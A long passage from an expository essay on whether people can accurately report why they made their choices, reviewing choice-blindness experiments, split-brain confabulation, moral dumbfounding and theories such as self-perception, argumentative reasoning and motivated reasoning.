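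It would also explain why people did so well on questions that Ericsson and Simon would have distrusted. The questions came after 100 choices and asked about a general method, and such questions normally encourage people to theorise. But Ericsson and Simon allowed for an exception when people know their general procedure and use it on every trial.

Morris and colleagues suggest a more decisive experiment. Researchers could use a subtle visual cue to change how people weigh the attributes, in a way they would be unlikely to predict, and then ask them how their way of choosing had changed. If people reported the change accurately, neither a remembered plan nor a theory about themselves would easily explain their accuracy.

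### How far the result extends

The task made introspection easier. The attributes were named on the screen, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to report it later. Few real decisions come with their attributes set out in a table, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelt it out for them.

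Many participants also chose in a way that was easy to report. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. But without these people, the averages for homes fell only to 0.75 and 0.82. The average for films, where about 15 per cent had used a single attribute, fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

People also choose by one reason when the options aren't presented in tables. Leisti, Vaahteranoksa and colleagues (2022), in *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, asked people to choose the better of two photographs and explain the choice in their own words, and one-reason decisions prevailed. They didn't supply a list of attributes because a list can draw people's attention away from what they would normally consider important. If that is right, the tables may have made it easier for Morris and colleagues' participants to report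 their weights, but also changed those weights.

People may find it harder to describe their method without such help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people made a series of choices about who should receive a kidney. Many agreed that they had decided by giving weights to the patients' features, but in interviews they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. The interviewers had the impression that people's reasons for particular decisions revealed more than their descriptions of a general method. This impression is not a measurement of accuracy, but it fits Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask about specific occasions.

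Accuracy also varied widely between people. Some of Morris and colleagues' participants were almost perfectly accurate, and others did worse than chance. The researchers tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including questionnaires about self-reflection and insight and tests of attention and reasoning, but found none that was reliable. People who described themselves as insightful were not noticeably better at describing their choices. Some of the variation is probably noise, since each person's correlation was calculated from only nine pairs of numbers. Even so, asking someone how well she knows herself would tell an employer little about whether to trust her account of a decision.

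### When reports are likely to be accurate

People seem most likely to report accurately how they made a choice when they attended to the relevant features, had words for them, and used much the same method each time. Asking them soon afterwards should also help, as should asking what they considered rather than what they would have done in other circumstances. Morris and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so it is uncertain how much each one matters.

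The stocking study met hardly any of these conditions. Each shopper chose once, and position was not a feature she was looking for. She also had to judge the quality of the stockings herself, whereas a person choosing between homes could read the quality of the kitchen in a table. Position could therefore affect how good a pair seemed.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reporting an attribute one perceived from identifying the cues behind the perception. A shopper who said she chose a pair for its knit may have been right that the knit seemed finest to her without knowing what made it seem so.

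Morris and colleagues did not test whether people would notice an influence like the position of a home on the screen. They randomised which home appeared on which side, and their models had no term for a preference for one side. They also excluded anyone who had picked the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. A slight preference for the right among the remaining participants would have appeared as noise in the models. A participant could therefore report correctly that size mattered four times as much to her as quiet, without knowing that she tended to pick the home on the right.

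## Do people notice when they are handed a choice they did not make?

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the method of secretly swapping people's choices, which can identify individuals who explain a choice wrongly, as the stocking study could not. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick:

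1. He holds up two cards with different faces. Behind each one he has hidden a second card that shows the opposite face.
2. The participant points to the face she prefers.
3. He lays the cards face down and slides the hidden one towards her, so that she receives the face she rejected. His sleeve covers the card she actually chose.
4. She picks up her card about two seconds after the faces went out of sight, and he asks why she chose it.

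Johansson and colleagues tested this by secretly swapping what people had chosen for something they had not. Two of the 120 participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and objected at the time to 46, or 13 per cent. Including everything that people said in an interview afterwards, the total was still no more than 26 per cent. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, although the experiment measured whether people reported the swaps, not whether they noticed them.

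People were no better at catching swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. They caught more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, instead of two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they objected at once to no more than 27 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, the experimenter described an imaginary study with secret swaps to the people who had given no sign of noticing any, and 84 per cent of them said they would have noticed.

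### Explaining the wrong face

The experimenter also asked people to explain their choices on three trials without a swap. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged the two kinds equally detailed, emotional and confident. They also found no increase in short answers, hedging or nervous laughter after a swap, though one would expect these from someone explaining a choice she didn't make. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

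Some explanations fitted only one of the two faces. A participant might say that she chose a woman for her dark hair when she had chosen a blonde. The dark hair cannot have caused that choice, so if she was sincere, she invented the reason. The experimenter can identify exactly which participants gave such explanations.

Another participant might say "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman. The woman in the picture originally chosen was smiling, so the participant still remembered something about that choice. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report, which goes too far. The remark describes the right face, but the smile may have had as little to do with the choice as the knit had to do with the shoppers' choice of stockings. An explanation such as "she has a nice face" fits both women, so it doesn't show which one the participant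 is describing.

If people explain swapped and ordinary choices the same way, perhaps they invent the ordinary explanations too. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked harder for differences, using 391 explanations from another 80 people, who had detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. They counted many kinds of words, including some that are more common in lies, and used software to compare meanings. None of the differences they found would have survived a standard correction for so many comparisons, though they could easily distinguish men's explanations from women's with the same methods.

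This similarity is weak evidence that ordinary explanations are invented. A person asked why she chose a face will naturally look at the picture in her hand and say what is attractive about it, whether or not those features influenced her choice. The two kinds of explanation could therefore sound alike even if most of the ordinary ones were true.

### Jam, tea and moral attitudes

Moore and Haggard, in a commentary published with the 2006 paper, objected that nobody cares much which of two strangers is more attractive. They also thought people might suspect a swap but not want to admit it to the experimenter. They suggested trying moral choices, or giving people independent evidence that what they intend sometimes doesn't happen.

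For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a stand in a Swedish supermarket, posing as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. Each of 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then sampled their favourite again and explained why they preferred it. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter had secretly turned both jars upside down, so the shopper's second sample was the jam or tea they had rejected.

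Shoppers objected at once to 14.4 per cent of the jam swaps and 13.8 per cent of the tea swaps. Hall and colleagues also counted people who claimed afterwards to have noticed, and people who remarked only that the product tasted or smelled different the second time, which raised the totals to 33.3 and 32.2 per cent. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers showed none of these reactions to more than half of the swaps.

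Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This made no difference to how often they detected a jam swap, but they detected fewer tea swaps than the other shoppers (19.6 per cent against 46.3). Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, but they think it more likely that some of the other shoppers claimed to have noticed when they hadn't.

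Later experiments altered people's stated opinions. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, cite a 2012 study in which people accepted the reverse of moral attitudes they had just stated. They also cite reports that false feedback shifted voting intentions (2013) and preferences (2014). In 2026, researchers tried a similar swap on people who rate AI-written text. People notice some changes more readily than others. When researchers altered people's answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, people caught almost all the changes. Children caught about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate.

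A shift in someone's preferences after a swap does not show that she missed the swap, because she might have noticed it, decided the other option was just as good, and kept to that view.

### Did they notice and say nothing?

Grassi and colleagues tested this possibility in two experiments on a computer. In one, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and guessed which had scored higher in a photography competition. In the other, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces. Everyone made 30 choices, and after eight of them the computer showed the picture the person had not chosen. That picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the person had to explain the choice. At the end, the researchers told everyone that some pictures had been swapped and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

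| What people chose between | Swaps per person | Reported at once | Reported at once or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (2005) | 3 | 13% | At most 26% |
| Jams or teas (2010) | 1 | About 14% | About 33% |
| Photographs on a screen (2025) | 8 | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Faces on a screen (2025) | 8 | 59.8% | 71.7% |

Part of the difference in the last column may come from how the researchers asked. In the card trick, only people who said they had noticed something like a swap went on to look through their pictures for it. Grassi and colleagues gave the sheet to everyone, including people who had not mentioned a swap.

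Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap while it was running, but afterwards they picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing the picture anyway. Most people who reported only some of the swaps said they kept quiet about others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

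Answers given after a debriefing are suspect. In the face experiment, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them, while all 22 who answered the question afterwards claimed to have noticed. Some of the extra claims may come from people who learnt about the swaps and then convinced themselves that they had noticed.

Hindsight explains less of the photograph results. At least 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps before the debriefing. They also picked out the right pairs, wrongly picking fewer than one unswapped pair each, and the debriefing had not told them which pairs to pick. But they could have worked it out from memory. Someone who remembers choosing a beach and later explaining why she liked a forest can tell from the sheet that a swap took place, even if she noticed nothing at the time.

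With faces, people picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. This may be due more to the sheet than to what they had noticed, since they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they *had* reported.

Grassi and colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen in surprise, during the five seconds before each person spoke. On average, pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when people didn't report the swap. This evidence doesn't depend on memory or the debriefing. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and a 2023 study reported similar widening as a possible sign of effort in people who were unaware of the swap. The brain may register a mismatch without the person becoming conscious of it.

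The most informative cases are swaps that people neither reported nor picked out afterwards. Pupils widened after these swaps in the face experiment but not significantly in the photograph experiment, which had only 16 such trials with usable recordings. The pupil analyses were small, with 35 and 21 people.

These experiments also made swaps easier to notice than the card trick did. Photographs of different scenes are easier to remember than black-and-white pictures of strangers. Eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious, and people reported more of them as the session went on. Only 10 of the 41 people (24 per cent) objected to the first swap in the photograph experiment, although 31 picked it out afterwards. The 24 per cent is much closer to the 13 per cent in the card trick. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report of the swap,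 whereas Johansson and colleagues put remarks like the one about the smile in a separate category.

Using a computer may matter too, since people can blame a computer error or their own typing. A card that slides across the table from the side she pointed to gives a person little reason to doubt that it is hers. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks. (The computer cannot be the whole explanation, because Johansson and colleagues had run an earlier version with faces on a computer, and people detected only 32 per cent of the swaps by any measure.)

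### When the experimenter seems incompetent

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, came close to running the second test that Moore and Haggard had suggested. They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and then click a button to give a reason, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", or to report "I chose the other card". For three of the 15 choices, the computer swapped the chosen face for the other one. Between the first and second swaps, some students saw a fake Windows error and went to get help. An actor posing as a researcher then either fixed the problem very confidently or admitted that he wasn't really able to fix it.

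Before the error, the groups reported similar numbers of swaps. On the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error. By the third swap the difference was no longer significant.

In a second experiment, the actor pretended to be another participant and praised or criticised the laboratory in the waiting room. A quarter of the students who heard the criticism reported the first swap, and none of the others did, though each group had only about 20 people. In a third, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the research team sound more or less experienced. The effect was in the same direction, but again only on the first swap.

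Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. Someone who trusts the experimenter will need a stronger sense of error before she speaks up, since the mistake is more likely to be hers. This fits the second and third experiments, in which people who expected incompetence were also slightly more likely to report swaps that hadn't happened.

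However, the actor performed before the next pair of faces appeared, so the performance could have made the students look at the faces more carefully, rather than making them more willing to report what they would have noticed anyway. Marchant and colleagues found no sign that these students took longer to choose or felt more confident in their choices, which is slight evidence against the idea that they looked more carefully.

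### Forgetting, changing one's mind or keeping quiet

People might fail to report a swap because they forgot their choice, changed their minds, or noticed and kept quiet. What choice blindness implies about introspection depends on which of these happened.

If people forget which face they chose, their memory has failed, but they may still have known why they preferred that face when they pointed at it. The choice is a product of their thinking rather than part of the process, so forgetting it adds nothing to Nisbett and Wilson's case. The explanations people give do support the claim that they invent reasons, because someone who sincerely explains a choice she never made must be getting her reasons from somewhere other than a memory of choosing.

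Forgetting is a plausible explanation when people have two seconds to look at two strangers, but it does not explain the photograph experiment, where people later picked out 84 per cent of all the swaps. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. But the title of a 2023 preprint by some of the same researchers says that failures "persist in explicit detection tasks".

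If people change their minds, "I like her dark hair" may accurately describe what attracts them now and be false only about the earlier choice. Introspection of present feelings would then be working well, but the feelings would be easy to alter. Some evidence supports this. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, and one person who did not report a swap said, "It was a 50:50 decision."

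The confidence of Hall and colleagues' shoppers does not rule out that their original preferences were weak. Those who missed the swap were about as confident as shoppers whose jars nobody had switched, and the average rating was 8 out of 10. But they gave this rating after sampling the wrong jar, so they may have been confident in a preference they had just acquired.

If people notice the swap but keep quiet, perhaps because they think the wrong picture is part of the task, their memory and introspection have not failed and they are not confabulating. Johansson and colleagues doubt that many people did this in the card trick. Many participants were astonished when they learnt about the swaps, and it would be odd for someone who had secretly noticed a swap to insist that she would have noticed one.

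Marchant and colleagues' results also suggest that reluctance to confront an experimenter is not the main reason people leave swaps unreported. The students could report a swap by pressing a button, without accusing anyone in person, yet in the first experiment they reported only about one in five.

Noticing may also be a matter of degree. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied how people miss things while concentrating on something else. In one experiment, people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected red line flashed up at one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6 per cent correctly named the side it had been on, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Perhaps a quarter had seen the line and the rest guessed, or perhaps most had a faint impression that they didn't trust. A participant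 in the card trick could similarly have felt that something was slightly off about her card, but not strongly enough to say so.

All three things probably happen, in proportions that depend on the set-up. The photograph experiment is good evidence that people often keep quiet about swaps on a computer, but it does not show how many kept quiet in the card trick. A card trick with a single swap, followed by a memory test for everyone before any debriefing, would be a fairer comparison.

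It would not be very reassuring if people had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap in the photograph experiment, eight said afterwards that they had known the picture in front of them was the wrong one but had given reasons for it anyway. In the card trick, people explained swapped choices in as much detail and with as much confidence as ordinary ones. If some of those participants were also playing along, a listener could not have told from the detail or confidence of an explanation whether the speaker believed it.

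## Why do people give reasons that were not the causes?

Some of the people who explained a swapped choice were playing along, but others seem to have sincerely given reasons for a choice they never made, when they could have said "I don't know". Psychologists' explanations of this habit draw on studies of a few patients after surgeons had separated the two halves of their brains, and of students who condemned an act and then struggled to say what was wrong with it.

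### The shovel and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves, or hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, a picture to the left of where the patient is looking goes only to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. A picture to the right goes only to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

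The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known test of a split-brain patient in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed the patient's right hemisphere a snow scene and the left hemisphere a bird's foot. The left hand then picked out a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow, and the right hand picked a chicken, to go with the foot. When they asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient immediately said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it explained the shovel using what it had seen.

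Gazzaniga calls the system that does this the interpreter. He thinks that everyone has one and that it looks for order even where there is none. In one task, a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80 per cent of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68 per cent of the time, the same score they would get by guessing "top" on a random 80 per cent of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Gazzaniga reports that the right hemisphere ends up always guessing "top", while the left tries to work out the sequence and always has a theory about it.

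A more recent patient also gave a reason that seems to have been wrong. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) asked a 52-year-old woman to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She could not even form a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then got five of six patterns right with her left hand, so her vision was evidently good enough for the task. This is one remark by one patient after two failed attempts, and Bekir and colleagues call it anecdotal.

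Researchers have since questioned how divided these patients are. In the textbook account, patients cannot say anything about a picture on their left. But *Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, reported that two patients knew when something had appeared, wherever it was, and could respond with either hand or in words. They still could not compare two pictures on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious mind. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that one hemisphere might be passing cues to the other, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

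Researchers from both sides of this dispute then wrote a review together, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), and agreed that the evidence cannot settle whether such a patient has one conscious mind or two. Bekir and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, later found the classic division in all three of their patients with a completely severed corpus callosum, though they ran only a handful of trials on most tasks. A fourth patient, who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no division.

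Whether the patient had one mind or two, the snow scene led to the shovel being chosen, and the explanation about the chicken shed left the scene out. However, it is no longer safe to assume that the speaking hemisphere knew nothing about the snow. De Haan and colleagues point out that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something they couldn't identify.

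Patients can also be unaware that anything is missing. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, showed one patient pairs of shapes and asked him whether they were the same. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance and was highly confident 21 per cent of the time. With one on each side, he did no better than chance but was highly confident 52 per cent of the time. He also said these trials were easier. They would be for most people, because the shapes are closer to the centre of their vision.

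So a person can lack the information needed to answer a question, answer it anyway and not notice that anything is missing. But these patients lacked the information because of surgery, and their mistakes can't show how often someone with an intact brain lacks it too.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people often give reasons for their moral judgements that did not cause them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he describes interviews about a brother and sister, both college students, who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When they mentioned the risks of inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Only 20 per cent approved at the start and 32 per cent at the end.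 Many of the others eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

He explains it with what he calls the social intuitionist model, which works roughly as follows:

1. A situation triggers an intuition, a sudden sense of approval or disapproval that comes without any awareness of having reasoned.
2. The intuition produces a moral judgement.
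3. The person looks for reasons to support the judgement, usually because she has to defend it to someone.
4. Her reasons, or simply her disapproval, may trigger new intuitions in other people, and theirs may do the same to her.

Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgement on their own, but thinks this is rare. He believes moral reasoning mostly affects judgements when people reason with each other.

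Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that the people in these interviews had reasons all along, and that the interviewer had in effect told them to set those reasons aside. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable parts of the story were. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them (20).

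Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved and gave reasons. The interviewer listed the siblings' precautions to 19 of them and declared that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one of their reasons, and 13 now chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards these students were dumbfounded. Yet when Royzman and colleagues asked what the students believed, all 21 who disapproved said they couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences.

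Some students dropped reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Several had said that the siblings *could* have been harmed, which is true even if they were lucky and no harm occurred, just as drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, but seven of them later said they had no strong reason. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most students said they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

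This explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason that people gave afterwards for something they had done, at the prompting of an interviewer who had just shown them that they were inconsistent. Anyone who distrusts the students' reasons for condemning the siblings should be wary of their reasons for falling silent too. (About a third couldn't explain it at all.)

The students doubted the happy ending, but that also doesn't show that their doubt caused their disapproval. A student might have felt revulsion, condemned the act, and doubted the ending as a result. In a third study, Royzman and colleagues spread their questions over six weeks, partly so that students would be less likely to adjust one answer to fit another. After accounting for what students believed about harm, and whether they thought an act could be wrong without it, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding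 at about zero. This is strong evidence that people who condemn the siblings have reasons available. But revulsion can last six weeks, so the delay doesn't show what caused the disapproval.

A better test is to change the reason experimentally and see whether the judgement changes. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, used similar stories and drew some people's attention to harm that could have happened but didn't. These people judged the acts more harshly, so thinking about risk can affect a moral judgement. Disgust may have had an effect too. In another of their studies, where the couple were first cousins, people's ratings of wrongness correlated at 0.61 with how risky they thought the act was and at 0.80 with how disgusted they felt.

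The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund (2008) that distracting people with another task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their judgements. This is what one would expect if, as Haidt holds, conscious reasoning produces the defence of a judgement and not the judgement itself. But people might also have reached their judgements by quick, simple reasoning, such as "that's incest, and incest is wrong", which the distraction would disrupt less than it would disrupt a debate with an interviewer.

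Until recently, all this discussion rested on weak evidence. According to *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), Haidt's interviews had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and nobody had directly replicated them. The paper did find dumbfounding, but less than Haidt had. In two of its studies, 20 and 16 per cent of people were dumbfounded, or 32 and 24 per cent counting written answers that only declared the act wrong.

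Whether people can give reasons also depends on what they are asked to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when defending a judgement of the offender's character than when defending a judgement of the offensive act. Someone who cannot say what harm an act did may still be able to say what it suggests about a person who would do it. She may have been judging the offender from the start and had trouble only because the interviewer asked about the act.

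### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

People may give reasons even when they don't know the cause because they explain themselves in much the same way as they explain anyone else, as Nisbett and Wilson thought. If Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is right, an onlooker should reach the same conclusions about a person's attitudes as the person does.

Bem tested this using an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959). They had paid students either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got twenty. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. He thought a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so the students relieved their discomfort by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.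 Bem thought they had judged themselves as they would judge anyone else who praised a task for only a dollar, and concluded that they must have liked it. When he described the experiment to outsiders, they also guessed that the students paid one dollar had enjoyed the task more.

But people can reach the same answer in different ways. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave students a placebo and then had them write an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed the pill would make them tense hardly changed their opinions, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. If they had only been drawing conclusions from their behaviour, their beliefs about the pill should have made no difference. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) suggested as a compromise that dissonance explains opinion change when people clearly contradict their own opinions, and Bem's theory explains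 it when they go only slightly beyond them.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers takes Bem's idea further. He argues that people use the same mental system to work out their own thoughts and other people's. This system receives only sensory information, such as what a person sees, feels, pictures or silently says to herself. She can therefore be directly aware of a pain or a mental image, but has to infer from such evidence what she has judged or decided. The split-brain patient fits this account well, since the talking hemisphere could see which card the left hand was pointing to but had to work out why.

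Carruthers's theory, unlike the other explanations, predicts that no disorder will impair people's ability to understand others' thoughts while leaving their ability to know their own thoughts normal, because one system does both. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in *Mindreading* (2003) that some autistic people show this pattern. Carruthers replies that the people they cite could understand other minds to some extent, so the evidence does not clearly separate the two abilities.

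A common objection comes from Hurlburt's beeper studies. Some of his participants report having had a definite thought with no words or pictures in it, which seems to leave Carruthers's system with nothing to interpret. Carruthers answers that they may have inferred the thought from what they were doing and looking at, so quickly that they seemed to know it directly. He could also say that Morris and colleagues' participants described their way of choosing better than observers who saw every choice because the participants could draw on their own inner speech and feelings. These are fair replies, but they make the theory harder to test. If any advantage over observers can come from interpreting private evidence, greater accuracy alone can't count against the theory.

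### Giving reasons to other people

Carruthers's theory explains how people could arrive at a false reason, but not why they give reasons at all. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), argue that reasoning evolved for dealing with other people. People use reasons to justify their actions and persuade others, and evaluate other people's reasons to decide whom to believe. A reason can serve these purposes without describing what caused the act. The woman who says she took the flat for its light shows her friend that she is sensible and gives him some idea of what she will want next time.

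If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be lazy when they produce reasons and demanding when they assess someone else's. They should also reason better in discussion than alone. The psychologist Peter Wason's card problem is a good test of this. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

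David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students working alone solved a problem of this kind, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If 9 per cent of people can solve the problem alone, only about 40 per cent of such groups would include someone who could solve it and tell the rest. So discussion must have helped many groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

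Other theories could explain this too, since several people will have more ideas than one person. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that people assess reasons differently from how they produce them. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016), including Johansson, Hall and Mercier, tested this with a trick much like the card swap. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, more than half rejected it, and rejection was more likely when their original answer had been wrong.

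Critics of the theory point out that what reasoning is good at now doesn't prove what it evolved for. People also reason alone to plan journeys and repair bicycles, with nobody to convince. Mercier and Sperber can reply that reasoning may have uses besides the one it evolved for, and that if it had evolved as a general way of finding the truth, people would not be so much worse at checking their own arguments than a stranger's. This difference is a good reason to think that arguing with others matters to how reasoning works, but it is weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved.

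Mercier and Sperber's theory also suggests a different reading of the dumbfounding interviews. They expect good arguments to change people's minds. None of Royzman and colleagues' students changed their minds, but the interviewer's argument depended on a premise that the students did not believe.

### Learning from one's own habits

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that invented reasons have another use. People often act from instinct, habit or social custom, without weighing their beliefs and desires. These sources of behaviour can contain useful information that conscious planning cannot reach. When a person asks what beliefs and desires would have made her act sensible, and then adopts them, she puts some of this information into a form she can use when she plans.

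Suppose a woman always walks home along a canal. She fell into the habit because she felt calmer on the days she went that way, although she never noticed this. When someone asks why she does it, she says she likes quiet streets. This is false as an account of the cause, because she had never thought about quiet. But if she now believes it, she may look for a quiet flat and be happier there.

On this theory, the reasons people invent should change what they later believe and choose. In a long series of experiments, people who chose between two things they had rated equally later rated the chosen one higher. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that many of these results could have appeared even if choosing changed nothing. Ratings are rough, so someone who gives two posters the same score may still slightly prefer one, and will tend both to choose it and to score it higher the second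 time. In 2021, Kinneret Enisman and colleagues combined the results of studies designed to avoid this problem and still found that choices changed preferences.

Bem and Festinger would expect that too. Cushman's theory differs in implying that people should learn more from explaining a habit or an instinct than an accident, because an accident contains nothing worth learning. None of the experiments just described tested this. The swapped choices look like a problem for his theory, because a 2014 report found that people came to prefer faces they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen. They had not chosen those faces, so there was nothing in the choice to learn from.

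Cushman can reply that people are nearly always holding the thing they picked, so a mental process that relies on this will work well outside the laboratory. That seems right, but it means the theory needs a test in which researchers know what caused an act. They could train some people in a useful habit and others in a pointless one, ask both groups to explain their habits, and see whether the explanations helped the first group make better choices in a new situation.

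### Reaching the conclusion one wants

These explanations apply even when people don't care which reason turns out to be true, but the psychologist Ziva Kunda argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that they often do. People who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories for support and choose standards of evidence that favour it. But they cannot believe whatever they like, because they have to build a case that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer.

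This theory predicts that people with the same evidence will reach different conclusions if they want different things. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned each person a side at random, and offered a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. People on the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards than people on the defendant's. The difference was larger when people learnt their side before reading the papers, which suggests that knowing their side affected how they read the evidence.

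Mercier and Sperber could say that these people were preparing to argue, because each pair also had to negotiate a settlement. An experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) avoids this problem because the participants had nobody to persuade. Students tested their own saliva for a made-up medical condition, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some had learnt that no change was good news, and others that it was bad. Those who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

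But healthy students have good reason to doubt and recheck a test result that says they are ill, whatever they want to be true. The lawsuit experiment avoids this problem because chance decided which side people were on, so they had no reason to start with different expectations. Together, the two experiments make a better case for motivated reasoning than either does alone, although a critic could still find a separate explanation for each.

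Motivated reasoning is less mysterious than repression, in which people unconsciously push unwelcome thoughts out of awareness and keep them out. Wilson and Dunn concluded in their review that no single study had met all the criteria for showing that repression happens. Someone who retests her saliva simply wants more evidence for bad news than she would for good news, and she need not hide anything from herself to do that.

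Wishes also explain only some false reasons. The split-brain patient seems to have had little to gain from the explanation about the chicken shed, except perhaps to avoid looking foolish. That example fits Carruthers's theory better, though Kunda's may fit the reasons people give for shabby acts. The theories can all be partly true, because people might arrive at reasons by interpreting themselves, prefer flattering ones, offer them to others, and learn something from them.

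### Are accurate explanations also guesses?

Confabulation may seem to tell us about every explanation people give, including the correct ones. The argument goes like this:

1. When people confabulate, they work out a plausible reason without introspecting the real one.
2. To them, a confabulated reason seems just like a correct one.
3. Therefore, people also work out their correct reasons without introspection, and are right only when the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

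Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can seem alike and have different causes. A similar argument would prove that nobody can see. People with Anton's syndrome have lost their sight through brain damage but sincerely insist that they can see, and describe things that aren't there. Their descriptions seem to them like reports of what is in front of them. It doesn't follow that a sighted person who correctly describes a room is making it up.

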